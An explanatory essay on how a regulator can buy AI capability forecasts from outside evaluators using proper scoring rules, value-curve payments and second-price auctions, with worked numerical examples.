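# Buying AI capability forecasts with scoring rules and procurement auctions

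## Why a fee, a score or an auction alone does not buy a good forecast

A scoring-rule auction is a way to buy a forecast from an outside expert when the buyer cannot observe the expert's research or its cost. A scoring rule ties the expert's pay to how well the forecast fits what later happens, and an auction among several experts decides who gets the job and on what terms. Economists and computer scientists developed the method for forecasts in general, with examples such as weather reports and medical tests. None of them wrote about artificial intelligence, so applying their results to AI forecasts extends the theory in a way their papers do not test.

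Regulators, insurers, funders and the boards of AI developers need capability forecasts because some of their decisions depend on what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends independent validation and stress-testing of the models behind influential AI forecasts, because those models increasingly shape expectations and investment. It adds that decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because forecasts often don't show how their decisions would affect the outcome.

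### The purchase

Take a regulator that has to decide whether to start drafting rules for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It wants to know the probability that, by 31 December 2027, some agent on public sale will complete at least 70% of a held-out test: a set of software projects that nobody has published, so that no developer can have trained a model on them. It is willing to pay an outside organisation, the evaluator, to find out. (The figures in this example are illustrative.)

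The regulator is buying a capability forecast, which is a probability, or an estimate with a stated precision, for a result that an AI system will reach later under stated conditions. This is easy to confuse with an evaluation, which measures what a model does now. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains both. It combines evaluation scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It then extends this trend to forecast a further 1.8 units over three years. The paper presents the forecast as naive, since AI systems that help with AI research could speed up progress.

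Extrapolating a trend takes little work, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unreliable measurement among the main obstacles to capability forecasting. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. The rate of progress is also uncertain. According to the same report, studies suggest that algorithmic efficiency in language models improves about threefold a year, but they cannot rule out anything between twofold and sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a total gain of anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold. An evaluator may therefore be able to learn more by doing work beyond extrapolation.

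Before anyone does that work, the regulator and all the evaluators put the probability of the event at 0.2, which is the prior. One evaluator could improve on this estimate with a test that costs $140,000. It would run current agents on projects similar to the held-out ones, work hard to get the best performance out of them (capability elicitation), and measure how fast their scores rise with more computing power. There is a one-in-five chance that the results are strong, which would raise the evaluator's probability to 0.8. Otherwise, it would fall to 0.05. These are the two possible posteriors, or probabilities after the research.

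The posteriors have to average out to the prior, and they do:

(1/5 × 0.8) + (4/5 × 0.05) = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2.

If the possible forecasts after the test didn't average to the forecast before it, the evaluator would know in advance which way the test was likely to move its forecast, and should already have moved it. The same numbers imply that the test gives a strong result in 80% of cases where the event later happens and in only 5% of cases where it doesn't. It is generous to assume that research into the future of AI is this accurate.

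### What the buyer cannot see

Once the regulator has signed the contract, it cannot tell whether the evaluator ran the $140,000 test properly, ran a weak version of it, or didn't run it at all. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and the textbook case is an insurer who cannot observe how careful the insured person is. The regulator also faces a problem before it signs, called adverse selection. Evaluators differ in what research they can do and what it costs them, and each knows this about itself but has an incentive to misstate it to a customer. Braverman and Oshri (2018), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, treat the purchase of a probability forecast as a case of both problems, because the buyer has to pick the best expert and then get that expert to work as hard as the job deserves.

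The buyer also needs an honest report, because an evaluator that has done the work may still gain by reporting something other than what it found. In *A Truthful Two-Stage Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilistic Estimates with Unknown Costs* (2008), Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues count getting an honest report as a separate task for the buyer, alongside finding the cheapest capable forecaster and inducing it to spend enough on the estimate.

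For now, assume that the evaluator cares only about its expected profit from this contract, so it is indifferent to risk and has no stake in what the regulator decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) covers the case where the forecaster does have a stake in the decision.

### A flat fee

Suppose the regulator offers a fixed fee of $150,000 for the forecast. An evaluator that runs the test keeps $10,000, but it could keep the full fee by waiting a few weeks and submitting a forecast of 0.2 without running the test. Braverman and Oshri start from the observation that an expert has no incentive to provide an accurate forecast if no payment depends on the outcome.

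The regulator also can't catch the shirker by waiting to see what happens, because a forecast of 0.2 fits either outcome. A craftier shirker would submit 0.05. The real test produces that answer four times in five, so it looks like the product of research, and 80% of the time the event doesn't happen and the forecast looks right. The event happens in 5% of cases when the 0.05 is honest and in 20% when it is made up. That gap would show over a hundred forecasts, but the regulator is buying only one. An evaluator that hopes to sell forecasts for years may worry about its reputation, but a reputation for accuracy takes many settled forecasts to build, and most forecasts on AI questions settle slowly.

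### A scoring rule

The natural fix is to pay by results. A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number, here a sum of money, to each combination of forecast and outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they would always expect to earn less by doing so.

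Many reasonable-looking payment formulas fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose the regulator pays $10,000 times the probability the evaluator gave to the outcome that occurred. An evaluator that believes an event has a 0.8 probability and reports 0.8 expects 0.8 × $8,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $6,800. If it reports 1 instead, it expects 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000, so exaggerating raises its expected payment by $1,200.

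The quadratic rule cures this by charging for the square of the error. Write r for the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The payment is

a[1 − (r − x)²] + b,

where a sets the scale in dollars and b is a constant. To check that honesty is best, take an evaluator whose real belief is q, and set a = 1 and b = 0. Its expected payment is

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²]
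= 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is a loss unless r = q, so the rule is strictly proper. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) works through a version with a = 100. In that version, an analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 expects 81.25 from reporting 0.75 and is guaranteed 75 from reporting 0.5.

That ensures honest reporting but not effort, even though better forecasts earn more. Here is how the $140,000 test changes the evaluator's expected pay when a = $10,000 and b = 0, compared with always reporting the prior of 0.2.

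| What the test would show | How often | Expected pay for reporting 0.2 | Expected pay for reporting the posterior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior 0.8 | 1 in 5 | $4,800 | $8,400 | $3,600 |
| Posterior 0.05 | 4 in 5 | $9,300 | $9,525 | $225 |
| Average | | $8,400 | $9,300 | $900 |

Spending $140,000 on research would raise the evaluator's expected pay by only $900, from the $8,400 it can expect without doing any. It will therefore skip the research and honestly report 0.2. Braverman and Oshri trace this problem to the assumption, made in most of the literature on scoring rules, that the expert already has a belief to report. The owner of an expensive medical test has no opinion about a patient until the test is done, and needs a reason to do it. Liu and Saona also point out that a proper rule may pay too little for costly research, and that different proper rules can reward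 research very differently.

A better scoring formula helps only a little. Liu and Saona describe a result by Li and colleagues about contracts that keep every payment between zero and a ceiling. Under these contracts, the strongest incentive to do research comes from a rule that in effect offers two bets, one for reports above the prior and one for reports below it. With a $10,000 ceiling and a prior of 0.2, one such rule pays $10,000 if the evaluator reports more than 0.2 and the event happens, and $2,500 if it reports less than 0.2 and the event does not happen. An evaluator that skips the test expects $2,000 from either bet, and one that runs it expects $3,500. The gain from running the test is $1,500 instead of $900, still about 1% of the cost.

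The regulator could raise the stakes instead. Under the quadratic rule the test adds 0.09 × a to expected pay, so a has to reach about $1.56 million before the test pays for itself. At that scale an evaluator that does nothing expects $1.31 million for its trouble. The regulator can claw this back by setting b at minus $1.31 million, which changes no incentives because the deduction is the same whatever the evaluator reports. Now the idle evaluator expects zero and the one that runs the test breaks even. (It also faces a bill of about $750,000 if it reports 0.8 and the event does not happen, which many research organisations could not pay.)

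The regulator could choose a and b only because it knew that the test costs $140,000 and how far the results would move the evaluator's belief. If the test instead costs $180,000, the same contract buys no research. If it costs $60,000, the regulator pays $80,000 more than it had to. If the regulator asked the evaluator for the cost, the evaluator would name a high figure.

### An auction

Buyers usually use auctions to find out costs that only the sellers know. In a first-price auction, the winning seller is paid what it bid. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's economics prize, reports that companies commonly buy goods and services this way and that governments use it to award public contracts. A seller whose cost is $140,000 will bid more than that, and how much more depends on what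 it expects its rivals to bid.

In a second-price auction to supply a service, the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. A seller's bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not how much it is paid if it does. If it bids above its cost, it risks losing a job that would have made a profit, and if it bids below its cost, it risks winning one that makes a loss. Bidding its true cost is a dominant strategy, which means that it is best whatever the others bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that in the equivalent auction for buyers, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, each bidder should likewise bid what the object is worth to it.

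Suppose the regulator holds a second-price auction for the forecast and gives the job to the lowest bidder. One evaluator plans to run the $140,000 test and bids $140,000. Another plans to spend an afternoon reading and bids $2,000. A third plans to copy the prior and bids $100. The third wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of $2,000, and reports the prior, 0.2. The auction has worked as designed, because it selects the evaluator that can submit a probability at the lowest cost, however uninformative that probability is.

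The evaluator with the good test can also bid $100 next time, like everyone else. The price it receives does not depend on the forecast, so its cost of fulfilling the contract is also close to zero. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a self-interested forecaster may put cheaper resources into an estimate if it gains by doing so.

The regulator could write the $140,000 test into the tender, but it cannot observe whether the winner ran the test, or ran it well. The problem is acute with AI systems, because a half-hearted attempt to get the best out of an agent produces a table of scores, just as a thorough one does. Adding the $10,000 quadratic payment to the auction price does not help much either. An evaluator that copies the prior expects $8,400 from the score, so it could afford to pay for the contract. An evaluator that runs the test expects $9,300 and needs at least another $130,700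 to cover its costs, so the one that copies the prior still wins the auction.

### Where the combined mechanism came from

Scoring rules and auctions have to be designed to fit each other, and economists and computer scientists took some time to work out how. Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, had the basic idea for ordinary projects. Firms with private information about their costs compete in an auction for a contract whose terms depend on both the winning bid and the second bid, and which gives the winner a reason to keep its costs down. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied forecasters who could buy extra precision at a constant cost per unit that the buyer could not verify. Letting a single forecaster reveal its expertise through its choice of contract tended to be worth much less to the buyer than competition between forecasters. Clemen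 (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, treated scoring rules as contracts and showed how to set one so that an expert does the amount of research the buyer wants, provided the buyer knows the expert's costs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues removed the need to know those costs in 2008. In their mechanism the buyer names the precision it requires, the forecaster with the lowest reported cost wins, and the second-lowest reported cost sets the scale and constant of the winner's scoring rule. They caution that a small change to the payment rule can remove the reason to bid honestly. Braverman and Oshri, in work first circulated in 2014, removed the required precision as well. Their buyer announces what each possible posterior is worth to it in money, and the evaluators bid for the right to be paid on that basis.

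## Paying an evaluator by the value of what it finds

A quadratic payment motivates an evaluator to do research only if its scale is large enough, and so far the regulator has had to know what the research costs to choose that scale. Braverman and Oshri instead set the scale by paying the evaluator what its forecast is worth to the buyer, here the regulator. The regulator can work out what it would do with a test's results even if it has no idea what the test costs.

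### From a decision to a value curve

A forecast is worth money to a buyer if it might change what the buyer does. Suppose the regulator has a small team that monitors AI agents. It can keep the team as it is, start drafting rules now, or disband the team and spend the money elsewhere. The table gives illustrative payoffs relative to keeping the team.

| Option | If the event happens | If it does not |
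|---|---|---|
| Keep the team | $0 | $0 |
| Start drafting | +$1,200,000 | −$1,200,000 |
| Disband the team | −$525,000 | +$75,000 |

If the regulator holds a probability q, drafting has an expected payoff of $1,200,000 × q − $1,200,000 × (1 − q), or $2,400,000 × q − $1,200,000. Each option's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against q, and the regulator picks the option whose line is highest at its q. It disbands the team if q is below 0.125, starts drafting if q is above 0.5, and otherwise changes nothing. The upper edge of the three lines is the value curve, P(q), which gives the value to the regulator of each possible posterior. At the prior of 0.2, the regulator changes nothing, so P is zero.

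The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on the curve never passes below it. Braverman and Oshri prove this from the buyer's freedom to ignore what it learns. Whatever option is best at 0.2 is still available at 0.05 and at 0.8, so the regulator's average payoff after the research can't be lower than its payoff without it. In the example, the $140,000 test leads to a posterior of 0.8 one time in five, worth $720,000, and to 0.05 otherwise, worth $45,000. The average is $180,000, against zero without the test. (This assumes that the regulator's choice does not itself affect whether the event happens.)

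A finite list of options gives a curve with kinks, here at 0.125 and 0.5. Braverman and Oshri assume a smooth curve, which suits a buyer with a continuous range of options, such as how many people to put on the drafting. From here on, the regulator has that finer choice, and its value curve is

P(q) = $2,000,000 × (q − 0.2)².

This curve touches the kinked one at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 and lies above it everywhere else, since extra options can only help.

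### The tangent-line payment

The evaluator reports a probability r. The regulator draws the tangent to the value curve at r, meaning the straight line that just touches the curve there. If the event happens, the evaluator receives the height of that line at q = 1. If it doesn't happen, the evaluator receives the height at q = 0. Either way the regulator deducts a fixed fee, F, which the auction sets. With P′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, the payments are

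P(r) + (1 − r)P′(r) − F if the event happens, and
P(r) − rP′(r) − F if it does not.

For an event with more than two possible outcomes, the line becomes a plane and the rule is otherwise the same.

At r = 0.8 the example's curve has a height of $720,000 and a slope of $2,400,000. With F at zero, the evaluator receives $720,000 + 0.2 × $2,400,000 = $1,200,000 if the event happens, and $720,000 − 0.8 × $2,400,000 = −$1,200,000 if it doesn't.

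| Report | Pay if the event happens | Pay if it does not | Expected pay if the report is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +$1,200,000 | −$1,200,000 | $720,000 |
| 0.2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.05 | −$525,000 | +$75,000 | $45,000 |

These figures match those in the table of options because the tangent at r is the payoff line of whichever option is best at r. If the evaluator reports 0.8, the regulator drafts rules, and the evaluator receives whatever the drafting turns out to be worth. If the event doesn't happen, the evaluator owes $1.2 million.

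For this particular curve, the payment also has a simple reading in terms of accuracy. With x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, it comes to

$2,000,000 × [(x − 0.2)² − (x − r)²] − F.

The first squared term is the prior's error and the second is the report's error, so before the fee the evaluator gains only if its report is more accurate than the prior.

The idea is older than the auction. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy looked back on a paper from 1956 about paying a weather forecaster to run the experiments that the customer would have run. The solution, McCarthy (1981) wrote, amounts to selling the forecaster the customer's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the prior probabilities. McCarthy left the price of the business to bargaining. In Braverman and Oshri's contract that price is F. (McCarthy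 also recalled that a colleague had found an error in the 1956 paper for events with just two outcomes. The proof below covers that case directly.)

### Why an honest report pays best

Suppose the evaluator believes the probability is q and reports r. Its expected pay is

q[P(r) + (1 − r)P′(r)] + (1 − q)[P(r) − rP′(r)] − F
= P(r) + (q − r)P′(r) − F.

This is the height at q of the tangent drawn at r, minus F. If the evaluator reports honestly, r equals q, the middle term disappears, and it expects to earn P(q) − F. If it reports anything else, the tangent touches the curve at some other point. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the tangent's height at q can't exceed P(q). If the curve has no straight stretches, that height is strictly less than P(q), and every dishonest report earns less on average than an honest one.

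In the example, the loss is exactly $2,000,000 × (q − r)². An evaluator that believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 gives up $20,000. An evaluator that skips the test still believes 0.2. If it submits 0.05 because the real test usually produces that answer, it expects to lose $45,000. If it submits 0.8, it expects to lose $720,000. Its best option is to report 0.2 and receive nothing, before the fee.

The kinked curve works too, because the proof requires only a supporting line, one that touches the curve at r and never rises above it. A kink has many such lines, and Boutilier allows the buyer to use any of them. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) likewise finds that the choice between equally good decisions can change particular scores but not whether the rule is proper.

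Straight stretches weaken the incentive, though. If the regulator has only its three original options, every report above 0.5 leads to drafting and earns the same payments, so an evaluator that believes 0.8 loses nothing by reporting 0.6. The regulator still learns which option is best, but it can't rely on the reported probability. If it also wants the evaluator's actual probability, perhaps because other agencies will use the forecast, it can mix in a small share of a strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic rule. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, point out that an arbitrarily small share is enough.

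### Why the payments have to be these

Braverman and Oshri show that a buyer can't soften the payments, for example by trimming the largest loss, and still have a contract under which honesty is best and an honest evaluator with belief q expects exactly P(q) − F. For any report r, the contract sets one payment for each of the two outcomes, so the expected pay from reporting r is a straight line in the evaluator's belief. That line has to meet the curve P(q) − F at q = r. If it is not the tangent there, it rises above the curve on one side of r, and an evaluator whose belief falls where the line is higher earns more in expectation by reporting r than by reporting honestly.

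Suppose the regulator limits the loss on a report of 0.8 to $1,000,000 and lowers the prize to $1,150,000, so that an evaluator that honestly reports 0.8 still expects $720,000. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.75 would expect $605,000 from an honest report but 0.75 × $1,150,000 − 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $612,500 from reporting 0.8, so it has an incentive to exaggerate.

The proof relies on the curve being smooth. At a kink, several contracts have both properties. Even with a smooth curve, the contract is unique only if the buyer insists on paying P(q) − F at every posterior. Otherwise, the buyer can add McCarthy's side bet, which could give the evaluator $80,000 if the event happens and take $20,000 if it doesn't, whatever the report. At the prior of 0.2, that bet is worth nothing on average. Since the possible posteriors average out to the prior, this is true under any research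 plan, so the bet changes neither the report nor the research. It only moves money between the two outcomes. The earlier quadratic contract, with its constant deduction, differs from this section's contract by a bet of the same kind once the two have the same scale. An idle evaluator gets zero on average under the quadratic contract but bears risk, while under this section's contract it gets zero for certain.

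### The evaluator's choice of research

An evaluator's expected profit from a research plan is the average of P over the posteriors the plan might produce, minus F and the cost of the research. Since F is the same for every plan, the evaluator picks the plan whose value to the regulator most exceeds its cost. A regulator with its own laboratory and the same costs would choose the same plan.

Besides the $140,000 test, the evaluator in the example might be able to run a smaller version with fewer projects and little elicitation, or a larger version with more of both. Here are the calculations with F set to zero.

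| Plan | Cost | Possible posteriors | Expected pay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | $0 | 0.2 | $0 | $0 |
| Cut-down test | $30,000 | 0.5 (1 in 4) or 0.1 (3 in 4) | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Full test | $140,000 | 0.8 (1 in 5) or 0.05 (4 in 5) | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| Larger test | $240,000 | 0.9 (1 in 5) or 0.025 (4 in 5) | $245,000 | $5,000 |

The evaluator runs the full test. Its expected profit of $40,000 equals the net research value, U, which is the expected value to the buyer of the evaluator's best plan minus the plan's cost. The regulator doesn't need to see this table, and the contract doesn't include tests or costs. Braverman and Oshri place almost no restrictions on the plans. Each plan is a set of possible posteriors that average to the prior, and has a cost. The evaluator can always choose to do nothing, which costs nothing.

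The value curve also means that no evaluator would spend more than $320,000 on a test. That is the average value of knowing the outcome for certain, which would be worth $1,280,000 one time in five and $80,000 otherwise.

Any gain for the regulator, however, has to come from F. If F is zero, the regulator pays out, on average, exactly what the forecast is worth to it, and the evaluator keeps the whole $40,000.

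### Writing down the curve

To draw a value curve, a buyer lists its options and the outcomes that matter, and assigns a monetary value to each combination of option and outcome. It then subtracts the payoffs of the option it would choose at the prior. The curve is the highest of the resulting lines at each probability, and it need not be symmetrical. Braverman and Oshri give the example of an aircraft engine. It needs repair whether the chance that it is broken is 80% or 90%, but the difference between an 80% and a 90% chance that it is sound matters a great deal.

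The choice of which outcomes to forecast can change the decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes an organisation that can keep its old software or deploy a new system. It values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The respective probabilities are 0.05, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05 with the old software, and 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20 with the new system. The old software has a slightly higher expected value, at 7.6 against 7.45. If the organisation asks only about success and failure, and treats both kinds of success as equally likely and both kinds of failure as equally likely, the new system appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4. This grouping hides the fact that most of the new system's failures are major. A regulator that asks only whether an agent will reach 70% on a test runs the same risk if scores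 of 65% and 20% call for different responses.

The sums of money are harder to find, as recent models of AI release decisions show. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, consider a developer with a new model that is good at finding security flaws. It can release the model to everyone, give defenders a head start, or withhold it from both sides. Its payoff is the welfare of the defenders minus a cost for each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues took the speed at which users install patches from published data, but they could not observe the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values. The best head start shrinks as delay becomes more expensive, and only within a certain band of costs is it best to give a head start of limited length. At a cost they chose inside that band, the best head start for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 12 weeks if the model contained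 one software vulnerability and 24 weeks if it contained two. (Anthropic did give selected partners early access, in a programme called Project Glasswing.)

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for releasing AI models, from access through the developer's own servers to free downloads with minimal restrictions. The comparison has thirteen inputs, including how quickly attackers and defenders could get a substitute elsewhere. Each policy is best for some values of the inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the ranges that Commey allows. Anyone using the comparison has to supply the social cost of a catastrophe. A developer's board could turn a comparison like this into a value curve by calculating the payoff of each policy with and without the forecast event. But a capability forecast would resolve only part of the board's uncertainty, and the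 curve would still depend on guesses about the rest.

### What a wrong curve does

Mistakes in the scale of the curve change how much research the buyer gets. If the regulator puts its value at half the true level, the full test earns $90,000 and costs $140,000, so the evaluator won't run it. The cut-down test only breaks even. Even an understatement of about 9% makes the cut-down test more profitable than the full one. If the regulator puts its value at twice the true level, the evaluator expects a profit of $250,000 from the larger test and $220,000 from the full one. It therefore runs the larger test, spending an extra $100,000 on research worth only $65,000 more to the regulator.

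A payment curve with the wrong shape rewards the wrong kind of research. Suppose the regulator has only its original three options but uses the smooth curve for convenience. The full test is still worth $180,000, but the cut-down test is worth only $11,250 to the regulator, because a strong result leaves it undecided between drafting and waiting. Under the smooth curve, the regulator pays $60,000 for the cut-down test. An evaluator that can offer nothing better would make a $30,000 profit by running it, even though the test costs more than it is worth to the regulator.

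Weather forecasting offers some evidence that a general accuracy score can favour the wrong forecaster for a particular decision. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on a year of European forecasts. The two were similar on general measures of temperature accuracy, especially 15 days ahead. The researchers then simulated growers deciding whether to protect their crops from frost. Growers' costs with the machine-learning model were up to 15% lower at that range for hardy crops, which suffer only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for sensitive crops. The cost figures used in the simulation were invented, so the percentages are no guide to real farms.

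A buyer can't avoid the problem by choosing a standard scoring rule, because every proper rule is the value curve of some decision. *Proper Calibeating* proves this and the converse, that every decision's value curve gives a proper rule. A regulator that pays by the quadratic rule is therefore buying forecasts for the decision that rule fits, whether or not it faces that decision. Paying by a decision's value curve also helps a buyer who wants interim results, because it never gives the seller a reason to delay revealing what it knows. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) characterises the measures of information that match the value of news in some decision problem, and shows that only these have this property when used as payments.

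Some buyers will still have no usable model of their decision, or won't want to publish one. The contract requires the buyer to show its curve to every bidder, and any kinks in the curve reveal the probabilities at which the buyer would change its decision. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather-dependent decision that someone had written down as an explicit cost function, and they suggest that such functions may often be commercially or politically sensitive.

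One fallback is to pay for information by the unit. A logarithmic scoring rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that the scale of the rule is the price of information. The full test yields about 0.35 bits on average, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, so the regulator would have to offer about $400,000 a bit to cover the test's cost. Another fallback is the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues find that when payments have a ceiling, it can fall arbitrarily far short of the two-bet rule that best motivates effort. But if the buyer needs a single rule for many situations, the quadratic rule comes within a constant factor of the best available. That result concerns how hard the evaluator works, so the buyer still has to decide how much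 the work is worth.

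## Choosing the evaluator by auction

The regulator's whole gain comes from the fee, F. It could set the fee itself, but the right amount depends on costs it can't see. The evaluator with the $140,000 test would turn down the contract at a fee of $45,000, but at $5,000 it would accept and keep $35,000 of the $40,000 gain. Braverman and Oshri instead have the evaluators set the fee by bidding against each other.

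### The steps and the right bid

The auction runs as follows.

1. The buyer publishes its value curve, P.
2. Each evaluator bids the highest fee at which it would take the contract.
3. The highest bidder wins, and its fee, F, is the second-highest bid. A random draw settles ties.
4. The winner does whatever research it likes and reports a probability. Once the outcome is known, it receives the tangent-line payment minus F.

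The winner may not resign. If it could resign without paying, it could bid any amount, do its research, and report only when the result was good enough to cover the fee. Under this rule, even a winner that does no research owes F.

An evaluator that wins expects a profit of U − F, its net research value minus the fee, so the most it would pay is U. To see why it should bid exactly U, let H be the highest rival bid.

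- If H is below U, the evaluator wants to win, because it would pay H and expect a profit of U − H. A bid of U wins.
- If H equals U, winning and losing both leave it with an expected profit of zero, so its bid makes no difference.
- If H is above U, winning would mean paying H and expecting a loss of H − U. A bid of U loses the auction and avoids this.

Bidding U is a dominant strategy because no other bid does better in any of the three cases. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to guess which case it is in. This is Vickrey's argument for the second-price auction, applied to the sale of a forecasting contract.

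### Three evaluators

Suppose three evaluators turn up for the regulator's auction, and each has one test worth running.

| Evaluator | Cost of test | Possible posteriors | Worth to the regulator | U, and so its bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $35,000 | 0.5 (1 in 4) or 0.1 (3 in 4) | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| B | $140,000 | 0.8 (1 in 5) or 0.05 (4 in 5) | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| C | $10,000 | 0.3 or 0.1 (even odds) | $20,000 | $10,000 |

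B wins and pays A's bid, so F is $25,000. B expects to receive $180,000 − $25,000 = $155,000 and spends $140,000 on the test, for an expected profit of $15,000. B is by far the most expensive evaluator, but it wins because its research is worth the most after subtracting the cost. An evaluator that copies the prior would win an auction on cost alone, but its U is zero, so it can't outbid anyone with a useful test.

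None of the bidders gains by changing its bid. If B bids $60,000, it still wins and pays $25,000. If it bids $20,000, it loses to A and gives up its $15,000 gain. If A bids $45,000, it wins at a fee of $40,000 and expects to lose $15,000.

Paying by results makes open competition safe here. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) studies purchases where the buyer can't observe or verify quality, so a very low bid may simply mean a poor product. The best auction for such a buyer can be one that accepts bids only within certain intervals, which limits price competition where it would harm quality most. The regulator also learns late how good its forecast was, but it pays only after the outcome is known, and the evaluators take this into account when they bid.

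The $15,000 is only an average, and B's actual results are nowhere near it.

| B's report and the outcome | Chance | Payment after the fee | Profit after the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, event happens | 16% | +$1,175,000 | +$1,035,000 |
| 0.8, event does not happen | 4% | −$1,225,000 | −$1,365,000 |
| 0.05, event happens | 4% | −$550,000 | −$690,000 |
| 0.05, event does not happen | 76% | +$50,000 | −$90,000 |

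B loses money 84% of the time. That doesn't bother the risk-neutral evaluator assumed so far, but it would bother most real ones.

The regulator, by contrast, bears no risk at all if its value curve is right. Before the fee, the payment equals whatever the regulator's decision turns out to be worth, so the regulator is left with F in every case. If it drafts rules and the event happens, it gains $1,200,000 and pays out $1,175,000. If it drafts and the event doesn't happen, it loses $1,200,000 and collects $1,225,000. (The gains from good rules go largely to the public, though, while the payments come out of the regulator's budget.)

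Since F is the second-highest bid, the buyer's expected gain is the second-best evaluator's U. Braverman and Oshri describe this as equivalent to having the second-best expert in-house. If the regulator employed A, the runner-up, directly and paid for its test, it would get research worth $60,000 for $35,000, a gain of $25,000. The regulator can't collect B's full $40,000 by charging B its own bid, because B would then bid less. The fee would fall to $10,000 without A, and rise to $35,000 if another evaluator could run B's test for $145,000.

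### A reserve bid

The fee can also be too low to cover the regulator's costs. Suppose running the contract costs the regulator $12,000 in staff time. If only B and C bid, the fee is $10,000 and the regulator loses $2,000 by hiring B.

Braverman and Oshri let the buyer guard against this with a reserve, which counts as a bid. If the reserve is the highest bid, the buyer hires nobody. If it is the second-highest, it becomes the fee. With a reserve of $12,000, B would pay $12,000 and the regulator would break even. Evaluators should still bid U, because the reserve affects them in the same way as a rival's bid.

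A buyer can also set the reserve higher than its own costs to get a better price. With all three evaluators bidding, a reserve of $30,000 would raise B's fee by $5,000, but one of $45,000 would leave the regulator without a forecast. The best reserve depends on what the buyer believes about the bidders, and *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) shows how to calculate it. In Myerson's example, a seller has no use for the object and thinks each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best reserve is then 50, however many bidders there are.

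Suppose the regulator has no administrative costs and thinks each evaluator's U is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $60,000. Its best reserve is then $30,000, which gives these average results.

| Evaluators bidding | Average gain without a reserve | Average gain with a $30,000 reserve | Chance of hiring nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $15,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $25,000 | 1 in 4 |
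| 3 | $30,000 | $31,875 | 1 in 8 |

With three bidders, the reserve raises the average gain by only about 6%, and one time in eight it leaves the regulator without a forecast that was worth having. A regulator that badly needs a forecast might reasonably skip the reserve.

### Whether a buyer could do better

Braverman and Oshri write that, with a reserve, their mechanism "is the best we can do", and cite Myerson. If the goal is to hire the evaluator with the highest U, the auction without a reserve always does so. Myerson's result is instead about the seller's own expected gain, and it needs conditions that Braverman and Oshri don't list.

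In Myerson's model, the bidders and the seller are risk-neutral, each bidder's value is independent of the others', and the seller knows the probability distribution of each value. The seller should rank bidders by

c(U) = U − (1 − G(U)) / g(U),

where G(U) is the probability that the bidder's value is at most U, and g(U) is the density there. The fraction reflects what the seller has to leave the bidder to stop it from understating its value. The second-price auction with a reserve is optimal only if all the bidders have the same distribution and c rises steadily with U. Under those conditions, switching to a first-price auction wouldn't help either. Myerson shows that two auctions earn the same on average if they always pick the same winner and leave a bidder with the lowest possible value with nothing.

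The evaluators in an AI forecasting auction are unlikely to look alike to the regulator. One might be a large laboratory with early access to new models and another a group of four people. A bidder whose U is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to b gets a score, c(U), of 2U − b. Suppose A bids $25,000 and B bids $40,000, and the regulator thinks A's U could be anything up to $40,000 and B's anything up to $60,000. A then scores $10,000 and B scores $20,000, so B wins. B's fee is $35,000, the lowest bid that would have matched A's score, rather than A's bid of $25,000. If the regulator instead thinks B's U could be as high as $80,000, B scores zero and A wins, although B's research is worth more. Handicapping the stronger bidder earns the regulator more on average because it discourages that bidder from bidding low, but the regulator sometimes hires the evaluator whose research is worth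 less.

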